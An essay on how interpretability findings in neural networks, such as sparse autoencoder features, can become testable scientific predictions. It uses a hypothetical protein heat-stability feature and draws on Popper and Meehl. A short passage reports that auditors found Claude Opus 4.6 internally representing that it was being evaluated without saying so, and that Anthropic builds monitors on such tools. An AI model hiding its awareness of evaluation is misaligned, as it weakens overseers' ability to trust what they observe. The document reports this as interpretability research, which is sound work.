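# Turning Features Found Inside AI Models into Scientific Predictions That Could Fail

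## What does a feature readout tell us, and about what?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks work on the inside. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with a very large number of adjustable values, and training changes those values little by little until the output fits the data. Nobody chooses how the finished network arrives at its answers. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that models acquire their abilities through learning rather than design, and that their developers mostly do not understand the mechanisms behind them.

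Much of this research serves safety, because people want to know what an AI system is doing before they rely on it. Other researchers want to use networks as scientific instruments. A network that predicts well about proteins or planets has presumably learned regularities in them, some of which may be new to science. Researchers could discover these if they were able to read them off the network.

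Suppose a laboratory trains a network on millions of protein sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and the network learns by filling in letters that its trainers have hidden. Inside the network, the researchers find a pattern of activity that is strong for some proteins and absent for most. Many of the proteins that produce the strongest activity come from microbes that live in hot springs, so the researchers label the pattern "heat stability". A colleague can test a protein's heat stability by heating it in solution and measuring its melting temperature, the point at which half of the molecules have lost their folded shape. Before that measurement, what the laboratory knows about proteins depends on how the researchers found the pattern and chose its label.

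### From activations to labels

When a sequence enters the network, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. A list of *D* numbers is a point in a space of *D* dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space, or a single unit (one entry in the list, also called a neuron), that responds to some recurring pattern in the input. Single neurons often seem to respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers use a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to look for better directions.

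Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, describe the usual construction. The autoencoder takes a list of activations *x*, turns it into a longer list *z* in which almost every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild *x* from *z*:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The *W*s and *b*s are the autoencoder's adjustable values. TopK keeps the *K* largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative entries to zero. Training minimizes the squared distance between the rebuilt list and the original. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a feature, meaning a direction in the first network's activity, and the matching entry of *z* measures how strongly that feature is active. The zeros are meant to reflect that a dataset covers many topics while any one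 sentence or protein involves only a few.

The training objective rewards accurate rebuilding and makes no reference to meaning. Researchers add words such as "heat" only afterwards, by looking at which inputs activate a feature most. There are too many features to label by hand, so they commonly give a language model some texts on which a feature is strong and some on which it is weak, and ask what the strong ones have in common. To score the answer, they have a language model mark which new texts contain the proposed concept, then compare the marks with the feature's activity on those texts. Peng and colleagues reproduce several examples, including a feature labelled "Byzantine Empire", which is active on English, French and Spanish passages about the eastern Roman state. Another, from an autoencoder for speeches in the US Congress, is labelled "A person named Katie or Kathryn".

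A feature readout gives a researcher the feature's label and a record of how strongly the feature is active on which inputs. A good score means that the label predicts the activity. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on single neurons in a language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and write a description of each. A second model, given only the description, could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. That accuracy is impressive, but random text is an easy comparison, and distinguishing a neuron's true trigger from a closely related one would be harder.

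A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to detect something they have already chosen. In the protein case, they would collect proteins with known melting temperatures, run them through the network, and fit a formula that predicts temperature from the activations. When the target is known in advance, probes tend to beat sparse autoencoders. Peng and colleagues review an evaluation by Kantamneni and co-workers with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on autoencoder features did no better than those trained directly on the activations, whether data were plentiful or scarce. Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising because an imperfect reconstruction holds less information than the original. They think the strength of autoencoders is finding concepts that nobody thought to look for,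 such as headline themes that go with more clicks. That makes autoencoders more interesting for discovery, but it also means their users often have no prior measurements to check a finding against.

The other tool is ablation, which means removing a feature's contribution and observing how the model's output changes. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a model's mixture-of-experts layers on each pass, the model's error measure rose by only 2.9%. Most of the activity inside that model seems to matter little to its output.

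Researchers disagree about which units to study. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence that neurons each do several jobs, and that it can study neurons directly, without an autoencoder. He counts each neuron's positive and negative extremes as separate cases and, from preliminary audits of another Qwen model, estimates that around 90% of these cases have one main job. He calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage depends on the threshold for what counts as one job. If he is right, many recent tools for finding features are unnecessary, but inferring a fact about proteins from a unit's activity is just as hard.

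### Microscope AI

"Microscope AI" means using a network to learn about its subject instead of putting it to work. Nick Cammarata coined the term, and *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes the idea as Hubinger understood it from Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. AI development usually leads to agents, systems that take actions in the world. With microscope AI, people would train a model only to predict, look inside it to find out what it had learned, and act on that knowledge themselves. Olah illustrated the difference with Google Translate, which people value for its output. The microscope version would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge the system contains. Olah granted that microscopes would probably not be competitive with agents, and he placed most of his hopes for interpretability elsewhere.

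The plan depends on a strong premise, which Olah stated in an earlier essay that Hubinger quotes: "understanding your model has to imply understanding the data it works on". This is partly right. A network that predicts hidden amino acids far better than chance, in proteins it was not trained on, must be responding to real regularities in protein sequences. But the sequences in a database are not a representative sample of proteins, because biologists collected them unevenly and related organisms contribute many near-copies. The network's overall accuracy is also weak evidence about any one of its thousands of features, since it might predict equally well without that feature.

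### Four claims about one feature

Somebody who announces that the protein network "has learned heat stability" could mean any of the following.

1. The information is present: one can work out from the activations, better than by guessing, which proteins withstand heat.
2. The network uses the information when it fills in hidden amino acids.
3. The label is correct: "heat stability" describes what the feature responds to.
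4. The world is that way: proteins with the pattern that activates the feature really do melt at higher temperatures, including proteins that nobody has measured.

A successful probe supports the claim that information is present in a network's activations, but it is weak evidence that the network uses that information. The network calculates its activations from the sequence, so they can contain much of the sequence's information whether or not later layers use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence from both brains and artificial networks that encoded information may go unused. In human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it. Language models encode grammatical properties that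 their task does not require, and a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much a property affects the model's behaviour.

Ablation gives evidence about whether a model uses a component, but the results can be hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance, meaning that interfering with a component changes the outcome, from causal role, meaning what the component does. They give an example from neuroscience, in which briefly silencing a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts singing at once, yet the bird recovers its song after the region is permanently destroyed. The sudden silencing had disrupted circuits further along, so the loss of song did not reliably show what the region itself does. In language models, ablation can instead make a component look less important than it was, because later components can partly make up for the loss, by an amount that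 varies from input to input. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to state beforehand which operation a component performs, which downstream quantities should change when they disturb it, and which should stay the same.

Suppose the protein laboratory does all this and finds that removing the feature makes the network worse at restoring hidden letters in one group of proteins but not in others. This result shows only how the feature affects the network's predictions of letters. The network's task doesn't involve temperature, and "heat stability" is still the researchers' interpretation of a list of proteins. "Comes from a hot-spring microbe" would fit much of the same list. To test the label, the researchers would need proteins that fit only one of the two descriptions, such as a heat-resistant protein from an organism that lives in cool water.

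Even a correct label could fit every protein in the database and fail for the next one made in the laboratory. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a rule may describe a model faithfully while the model is wrong about the world. The paper distinguishes fidelity to the model from recovery of the process that generated the data, and both of these from validity under intervention. Testing the protein feature by intervention would be demanding, because researchers would have to alter a protein until the feature became active and then find that the altered protein melts at a higher temperature than the original. A pattern that merely marks descent from heat-loving ancestors could predict melting temperatures quite well in natural proteins, yet fail to raise the melting temperature of a new protein when engineers copy it in.

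Any of the first three claims can be false even when a later one is true. For example, if the feature actually tracks hot-spring origin, its label is wrong, but a new protein that activates it will probably still melt at a high temperature, because proteins from hot springs generally do.

Hu and colleagues argue that what researchers find in a network trained on data from a scientific domain is at first only "a source of hypotheses about that domain". They reason that a model may predict well in a way that differs from the process behind its training data, so researchers cannot assume that the two correspond. Evidence for the hypotheses has to come from new datasets, experiments, measurements of the kind the field already trusts and, where possible, sources that do not depend on the model at all. For example, an instrument measures a melting temperature in the same way whether or not the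 network exists.

This seems right, and hypotheses are still worth having, since a model trained on millions of sequences may yield ones that no biologist would have reached. But the paper is a conceptual argument and gives no example of a hypothesis taken from a model to a laboratory. Hu and colleagues ask for "precise" hypotheses and for predictions that discriminate between rival accounts, but they don't explain how to tell whether a hypothesis is precise enough. "Proteins that activate this feature are more heat-stable" and "this protein will melt at 71 degrees, give or take 2" would both count as testable hypotheses, though the second is much more likely to be wrong.

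### Where things stand in late 2026

In a position paper that appeared in November 2026, Gao and colleagues write that they know of no validated way to get reliable explicit knowledge from what foundation models for structured data capture. Foundation models are large models that developers train once on broad data and then apply to many tasks, and structured data includes tables, graphs and time series. By explicit knowledge they mean rules, equations or graphs that other people can read, check and correct, together with the conditions under which they hold. They mention some successes, such as force laws that researchers recovered from specially designed networks, but consider them narrow. Their conclusion is about general methods in the literature they examined, so a single well-tested finding from one model would not contradict it.

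Two of the largest industrial teams have turned to more immediate problems. Smith and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team no longer focused on ambitious reverse-engineering. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long aimed to break networks down completely into interpretable components, but it now favours work that should help safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months. A full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to get. Translating internal activity into text is going well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it, though Lindsey does not think these tools are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

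Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, show how such a translation can work. One copy of a language model turns a list of activations into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. The descriptions become more informative during training, and they helped Anthropic's auditors notice cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented that it was being evaluated but did not mention this in its output. Training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the team checked its case studies by independent methods. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a simpler tool, an improved "Jacobian lens", which applies one fixed linear formula at each layer to read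 out the concepts a model represents midway through its calculation.

An auditor studies the model itself, so a correct description of its internal state is most of what the job requires. A biologist also needs a claim about proteins, which a better translation of the model's internal state does not supply. The two halves of a natural language autoencoder start as copies of the model under study, which works because that model can write. A network that produces only amino-acid letters cannot describe its own activations in English, so the method cannot be used on it unchanged. The researchers with the "heat stability" feature would still have to label it the older way, by looking at the proteins that activate it most and deciding what they have in common.

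## Why does one feature fit so many different claims?

Suppose the protein laboratory has settled on the label "heat stability" and wants to know whether proteins that activate the feature withstand heat. The researchers first have to decide what to measure, in which proteins, and against what comparison, because the label doesn't specify any of these.

### How many claims two words can cover

Melting temperature is only one measure of heat stability. Biochemists also use the free energy of unfolding, Δ*G*, which measures how much more stable a protein's folded shape is than its unfolded one at a given temperature. For enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, they often heat a sample and measure how much activity remains. This gives either a *T*₅₀, the temperature at which a heating step of fixed length permanently inactivates half of the enzyme, or a half-life, the time the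 enzyme takes to lose half its activity at one temperature. *Fluorescence-Based Protein Stability Monitoring* adds the temperatures at which unfolding and clumping begin.

Often the choice matters little. Melting temperature and *T*₅₀ usually correlate very closely, according to *Engineering Strategies to Overcome the Stability–Function Trade-Off in Proteins*. Other pairs of measures can come apart. In the simplest description of unfolding, which *The Need to Distinguish Colloidal and Thermal Stability for Proteins* sets out, a protein is either folded or unfolded, and Δ*G* is zero at the melting temperature *T*ₘ. If the heat a protein absorbs in unfolding, Δ*H*ₘ, does not vary with temperature, then

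$$\Delta G(T) = \Delta H_m\left(1 - \frac{T}{T_m}\right)$$

with temperatures in kelvin. Take two proteins that both melt at 60 °C, one with a Δ*H*ₘ of 400 kilojoules per mole and the other with 200. At 25 °C their free energies are about 42 and 21, so they tie on one measure and differ by a factor of two on the other. In real proteins Δ*H* does vary with temperature, and *An optimized strategy to measure protein stability* warns that a shift in melting temperature is often a poor guide to the change in free energy.

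Even two measures of how well an enzyme survives heat can rank the same molecules differently. *Improved thermostability of creatinase from Alcaligenes Faecalis through non-biased phylogenetic consensus-guided mutagenesis* compares engineered versions of a bacterial enzyme. The version with the longest half-life had a lower *T*₅₀ than another version. It also kept less of its activity after 15 minutes at 60 °C, 68% compared with 80%.

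The choice of quantity is one of at least six that the researchers have to make. A short and incomplete list of options for each looks like this:

| Choice | Some options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | melting temperature; free energy; *T*₅₀; half-life | 4 |
| Proteins | all natural proteins; enzymes; one protein family; newly engineered proteins | 4 |
| Correlation or cause | proteins with the pattern are more stable; adding the pattern makes a protein more stable | 2 |
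| Size | any difference; a difference big enough to be useful; one stated value | 3 |
| Form | stability rises steadily with activation; it jumps at a threshold; it rises and levels off | 3 |
| Comparison | random proteins; close relatives without the pattern; proteins from organisms that live at the same temperature | 3 |

Multiplying gives 4 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 864 claims. The network also computes an activation at every amino acid, so the researchers must decide whether a protein's score is its highest activation or its average, which doubles the count to 1,728.

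These claims overlap a good deal, since saying that a difference is useful implies that it exists, but some are very different. "The feature captures heat stability" could mean that enzymes with higher activation have slightly longer half-lives than randomly chosen enzymes. It could also mean that copying the pattern into a new protein raises its melting temperature by 5 degrees. If the feature only marks hot-spring origin, the first claim is probably true and the second may well be false.

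### Choosing after the measurements are in

Half of the 864 claims are about correlation, and a researcher could check many of those 432 in existing databases within an afternoon. Suppose the feature has nothing to do with heat, and each check has a 5% chance of succeeding by luck. With *n* independent checks, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.95^{\,n}$$

which passes 50% at 14 checks and reaches 95% at about 60. Checks on the same proteins tend to succeed or fail together, so 432 of them are worth far fewer independent ones. They would still give a patient researcher a good chance of finding something, and a better one if the claim only has to get the direction right.

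Honest researchers can do this. They might first compare melting temperatures across all proteins and see no difference. Then they remember that the database mixes very different kinds of molecule, so they look at enzymes alone and find a small difference in the right direction. Somebody points out that half-life matters more to industry, and half-life shows a clear effect. Each step is reasonable, and the published claim might be true. But the researchers used the same measurements to choose the claim and to support it, so they would have found evidence for some version of "heat stability" almost whatever the feature was.

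### A different run gives different features

The feature itself also depends on choices, including some that nobody makes deliberately. An autoencoder starts training from random values set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and kept the model, the data and the data order the same. They paired up the features of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For the language model Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per autoencoder, only 30% were shared. For a much smaller model, 42% were. When they trained nine autoencoders on that smaller model, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

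A feature can have a good label and still not be shared between autoencoders. One unshared feature was labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", and the label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting the feature's activity. The closest match in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words. On average, though, features that appeared under more random seeds had better labels.

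Later work is less bleak, though the numbers depend heavily on the settings. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, and most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Those that almost never reappeared were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. They also mattered less to the model's predictions, which were damaged less by removing them than by removing a quarter as many stable features. As a group, though, the unstable features covered much the same region of the model's activity in every run. The autoencoders seem to have captured the same information but divided it into different features.

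Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the number of features that could be active at once. With 64 active, 64% of features reappeared under both of the other seeds, compared with 56% at 128 and 3.4% at 256. Most features at the highest setting had almost stopped firing, but even among the rest only about 16% reappeared. They also found that six easily computed statistics from a single run can predict which features will reappear, so a laboratory could roughly screen features without training more autoencoders. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction lies to its neighbours. Contrary to what they had expected, crowded features reappeared more often than isolated ones.

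The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstructions, so it had been missing information. Others were combinations of features the smaller one already had. To separate these combinations, they trained another autoencoder on the feature directions themselves, and it split an "Einstein" feature into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They illustrate how features combine with coloured shapes. A small autoencoder might have three features for colours and three for shapes, and need two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one has room for nine features, one for each pairing, and can describe the blue square with one. Training favours descriptions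 with fewer active features, so it favours the pairings.

The same could happen with proteins. A small autoencoder might have one feature for heat-stable proteins and another for enzymes, while a larger one has a single feature for heat-stable enzymes. A laboratory using the larger autoencoder would then make a claim about enzymes without intending to.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue instead that models build their representations from a fixed set of basic features, and that larger autoencoders recover more of them, starting with the most common. They tested this on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers. About 70% of the feature directions in autoencoders with 4,096 features had a match in every larger autoencoder, up to 131,072 features. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their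 directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. In one example, a broad feature seemed to split into narrow ones as autoencoder size increased, but allowing the smaller autoencoders more active features removed the split.

These results are compatible with a core of common, reproducible features and many rarer ones that vary from run to run. An unusual finding about proteins could easily be one of the rarer ones, so it makes sense to check whether the "heat stability" feature reappears under a few other random seeds before paying for laboratory work. Even if it reappears every time, the label could still be wrong, because the feature might instead track whether a protein comes from a hot spring.

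### Labels built from the strongest examples

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Those texts show what the feature responds to, but they can't show what it misses. To measure the misses, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. Most features in their main test, on Google's Gemma 2 2B, did well. But of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 to a fifth or fewer.

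The new texts that failed to activate a feature were mostly good imitations of its real examples. Human judges who did not know where each text came from rated 79% of them as indistinguishable from the real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of the real examples themselves. The problem affects only about 6% of the well-labelled features, but average sensitivity fell as autoencoders got larger. The researchers had to leave out features that were rare or needed long stretches of context, and those may behave differently.

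"Proteins that activate the feature are heat-stable" sounds like "heat-stable proteins activate the feature", but because the protein feature has low sensitivity, the first claim can be true while the second is false. Someone who used the feature to search for heat-stable enzymes could find good ones and miss most of the others.

A feature's label can fit some data and not others. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, identified a feature for prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested the feature on many genomes. In some genomes it was active only in the prophage regions, but in others it was noisy or active where there was no prophage. Its average score as a detector was 0.636, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a classifier built on the same model. The feature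 is useful for detecting prophages, but "prophage feature" is too simple a description of it.

Researchers can also build the label into the feature without meaning to. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a project on a model that predicts protein structures, the language model that writes the labels receives each protein's name and up to six entries about it from a public database. This surely makes the labels more informed, but it also steers them towards what biologists have already catalogued. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* describes an autoencoder for a model already trained on measured melting temperatures of nanobodies, a kind of small antibody. The paper acknowledges that the features are therefore not independent of those measurements. Finding a heat-stability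 feature in such a model is less surprising than finding one in a model trained only on sequences.

### Tests that an empty answer can pass

An obvious safeguard is to try the test on something worthless and see whether it fails. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines how far this safeguard goes. The study applies two tests to each candidate finding. A descriptive test checks the property that made the candidate look interesting, such as a feature being active mostly on one kind of input. A consequence test checks something else that should be true if the interpretation is right. The study then reports three rates:

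- the null acceptance rate, the share of deliberately worthless candidates that pass the descriptive test;
- the positive acceptance rate, the share of known good candidates that pass it;
- the consequence agreement rate, the share of accepted candidates, leaving out the worthless ones, that also pass the consequence test.

The plainest example comes from physics. To simplify a complicated system, physicists look for a few summary quantities that predict their own future, a property called closure. Now replace every state of the system with the number zero:

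$$Q(x) = 0$$

This "model" predicts that the next value will be zero, and it is always right because it has discarded everything that could change. It passed the closure test on 124 of 129 published chaotic systems. The other five failed because the program hit an undefined value, such as a division by zero, and not because the model was empty. More data would not help, since zero stays perfectly predictable.

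A second test helps by checking whether the quantities a physicist cares about can be reconstructed from the simplified description. It rejected the empty model on all 129 systems. On 24 artificial systems with known answers, closure alone accepted 47 of 72 worthless candidates, while the two tests together accepted none of them and all 24 correct ones. On the 129 published systems, however, no simplification passed both tests, because the method for proposing simplifications could only produce linear ones.

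Similar failures appeared elsewhere. A match in structure between two physical systems was not enough to show that a conservation law carries over from one to the other. A test based on that match accepted two of six cases in which the researchers had deliberately broken the symmetry. In the protein language model ESM-2, the descriptive test accepted 12 of 15 wrong mappings between versions of the model because it included a popular similarity score that doesn't depend on the mapping. Adding a test that disturbed one version and checked for the matching effect in the other ruled out all 15.

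Scientific claims can gradually become empty. The study borrows the term "vacuous repair" to describe a system weakening a failed conjecture until it is trivially true. Almost no experiment could refute the claim "Proteins that activate this feature respond to heat in a distinctive way", for much the same reason that almost none could refute *Q*(*x*) = 0.

The study's sparse autoencoder experiment shows that rejecting worthless candidates isn't enough. The researchers trained autoencoders on two layers each of two small language models. They assigned each feature a concept, the next word or word fragment most over-represented where the feature was active. A feature passed the descriptive test if that word was more than four times as common there as in the text overall. They tried four kinds of null feature on each of the four layers: a random direction, a scrambled copy of a real feature,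 a noisy copy, and a feature that almost never fires. All 16 failed, so the null acceptance rate was zero. But they were easy to reject, because none scored above 1.2, while the real features that were copied scored between 137 and 187.

Next came the consequence test, on text that had played no part in choosing the concepts. The researchers took the 150 most strongly enriched features in each setting, removed each one's contribution, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the concept word ($\Delta L_C$) and everything else ($\Delta L_{\neg C}$):

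$$S_f = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\mathrm{SE}[\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}]}$$

SE is the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the difference. A feature counted as supported if $S_f$ exceeded 1.96 and predictions of the concept word got worse. Of the 405 features that could be tested and compared, 45% were supported, compared with 0.5% of control features that were about equally active but had other concepts. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between these two shares ran from 29 to 58 percentage points.

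The controls almost never passed, so enrichment is informative, but more than half of the strongly enriched features did not show the specific effect that their labels suggest. The ablation test may have missed some real effects. The researchers checked it on directions that they had calculated to influence the concept word. In the smaller language model, the test detected 90% of these directions and supported 40% of the real features. In the larger model the check failed, so a missing effect there is only weak evidence against a label. When the researchers switched features on where they are normally inactive, 65% had support, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. This second test had no matched controls and was not in the original plan. The researchers also changed several details of the ablation analysis after seeing a first run, which had supported 46% of the real features and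 7% of the controls.

Another 191 features were dropped because their concept was too rare in the new text. For 118 of them, the concept was the "send" in "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in a single article and never in the text set aside for testing. Counting the dropped features as unsupported would lower the ablation figure to 0.31. So even in this careful study, the share of labels supported ranges from 0.31 to 0.70, depending on the test and on which features are counted.

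### Features that match but never fire

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a tiny artificial network whose features he knew. He trained autoencoders on it and looked for the autoencoder feature whose direction best matched each true one. Researchers often count a match as a successful recovery if the cosine similarity is 0.90 or more. Bal then presented each true feature alone and checked whether its match became active. If it never did, he called the match causally inert, because removing a feature that is already at zero changes nothing.

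The paper's abstract appears to be wrong in saying that up to 77% of features passing the 0.90 threshold were inert in a poorly trained autoencoder. The 77% is 17 of all 22 matched pairs, and Bal identifies only one of those 17 as passing the threshold. In a more tightly controlled rerun, 3 of 18 recovered features were inert in the poor autoencoder, and 2 of 22 in a good one. He also tried 83 concepts on a published autoencoder for GPT-2, with a looser threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven matches was inert. These samples are very small, and most of them come from a toy setup.

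The inert features in the good autoencoder had almost perfect matches, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, ignoring the sign. The artificial network had saved space by storing pairs of features at opposite ends of the same line. The autoencoder learned one direction per line, and because it passes only positive values, that direction became active for one member of the pair and never for the other. Pushing the network the opposite way along the line still produced the inert feature's effect, strongly and specifically. So a feature that is useless for monitoring something can still work well for controlling it. If a protein network stored "heat-stable" and "cold-adapted" at opposite ends of a line, a laboratory that compared directions and ignored the sign could give the same feature either label.

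### What discovery needs from a feature

Many users of autoencoders would accept most of this and keep using them. In their position paper, Peng and colleagues value autoencoders as a source of suggested concepts, which can be familiar as long as the researcher did not already know that they predict the outcome. Paulo and Belrose call the features a useful way of dividing up a model's activity, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying autoencoders of several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task.

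This is a good reply for claims about proteins. Two random seeds may produce different lists of suggestions, as two biologists might, and a suggestion from either list can be correct. The reply is weaker for claims about the network itself. If someone claims that the network represents heat stability as a single unit, that unit must appear again when the seed changes.

But if we accept that the feature is one of many and that its label is only roughly right, the evidence has to come from the later test. The laboratory would have to save the exact autoencoder, because a retrained one might not contain the feature, and fix the rule that turns activations into a score for each protein. It would also have to commit to one of the 864 claims before seeing the new measurements. The new proteins should not be near-copies of the ones the label was based on, or the result may be another "Townsend".

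Two kinds of control would show how much evidence a success or failure provides. The researchers could run the same test on other features that are equally active but have unrelated labels. If a third of those also predict heat stability, a pass is weak evidence for the claim. They could also include pairs of proteins already known to differ in melting temperature by about the amount claimed. If the experiment misses those differences, it could not have found the feature's effect either, so a negative result would not count against the claim.

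## Why did Popper and Meehl think a predicted direction tests so little?

Suppose the protein laboratory predicts, before taking any new measurements, that enzymes in which the "heat stability" feature is more active melt at higher temperatures. This prediction is directional, meaning that it gives the sign of a correlation (a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together) but not its size. The philosopher Karl Popper and the psychologist Paul Meehl gave reasons to think that measurements matching such a prediction would be weak evidence for the feature's label, and Meehl argued that collecting more data could make the evidence weaker.

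### Theories that rule things out

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* and *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper argued that a theory is informative because it rules out some possible outcomes, and that the more it rules out, the more informative it is. Informative theories are therefore less likely to be true, before anyone tests them, than uninformative ones. "This protein melts somewhere between 20 and 120 degrees" is almost certainly true, so an experiment to check it would teach us little. Popper wanted scientists to propose bold theories and test them where they seemed most likely to fail. He called a theory "corroborated" when it survived such a test, and he gave little credit for passing a test that almost any theory would pass.

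Popper's example of a theory that rules out nothing was Alfred Adler's psychology. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save a child. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Adler's followers saw confirmations everywhere, and Popper thought this was the theory's weakness.

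He contrasted it with Einstein's general theory of relativity, which implies that starlight passing the edge of the sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Newton's physics gives about half as much, 0.87 arcseconds, if light consists of particles that gravity attracts. In May 1919 two British expeditions photographed the stars around the sun during a total eclipse. Their main results were 1.98 arcseconds from Brazil and 1.61 from the island of Príncipe, with probable errors of 0.12 and 0.30. A second telescope in Brazil produced a value close to Newton's, but its images were out of focus, so the astronomers gave that result little weight. Popper admired the risk Einstein had taken, since a result near zero would have refuted the theory.

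If Einstein had predicted only that light bends towards the sun, the same photographs would have fit both his theory and Newton's. The astronomers could choose between them because the theories predicted different amounts of bending.

### Meehl's two urns

Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, argued that most of his colleagues tested theories in a way that gave any theory about an even chance of success, whatever its merit. A psychologist would predict from a theory, perhaps about unconscious motives, that one group would score higher than another, and then test the null hypothesis that the groups did not differ. If a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance less than 5% of the time under the null hypothesis, the result was "statistically significant", and the psychologist counted it in favour of the theory.

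Meehl first argued that a null hypothesis of exactly zero difference is almost always false. He used an example of two things that seem unrelated, children's speed at naming colours and their fathers' religion. They could be related because religion goes with social class, and class affects how much a child wants to do well at a school task. Class and occupation also link religion to intelligence, and intelligence is linked to vocabulary, including words for colours. The groups would have exactly the same average only if all these influences were equal or cancelled out perfectly. So there is almost always some difference, though it may be tiny and have nothing to do with the theory.

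He then imagined one urn with slips describing every possible theory in some area of psychology, and another with slips describing every possible experiment. Someone draws a theory and an experiment at random and declares, for no reason, that the theory predicts a higher score in the group labeled "experimental". Because a true difference nearly always exists and the labels are arbitrary, the prediction has the right sign half the time.

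A real study will miss some of these differences because its measurements are noisy or its sample is small, so worthless theories succeed less than half of the time. Better instruments, better design and larger samples help researchers detect more of the differences, which makes the test easier for a bad theory to pass. With perfect precision, they would detect every difference, and worthless theories would succeed half of the time.

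In physics, more precise measurement makes a bad theory less likely to pass. Physicists predict a number and test whether the measured value differs from it by more than the measurement error. As that error shrinks, so does the range of results that would count as agreement. Swoyer and Monson (1975) pointed out that the real contrast is between directional and point predictions, and that psychology comes into it only because psychologists make directional predictions much more often.

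Meehl compared the psychologists' practice to a weather theory that correctly predicts rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April. He also thought that reviewers made things worse by counting successes and failures equally. A failed prediction logically refutes the theory or at least one of the assumptions used to derive the prediction, but a successful one supports the theory only weakly, and hardly at all if its chance of success was one half to begin with. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), Meehl blamed reliance on significance tests for part of the slow progress of "soft" psychology and recommended a modified version of Popper's approach as a remedy.

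### What 55,000 students had in common

Meehl and his colleague David Lykken checked the claim that everything is related to everything else, using questionnaires from more than 55,000 high school seniors in Minnesota. They tested every pair of 45 variables, including birth order, religion, mother's education, dancing and interest in woodworking. The relationship was statistically significant in 91% of pairs. Most variables were significantly related to all but three of the others, and the exceptions mostly involved a few poorly measured variables.

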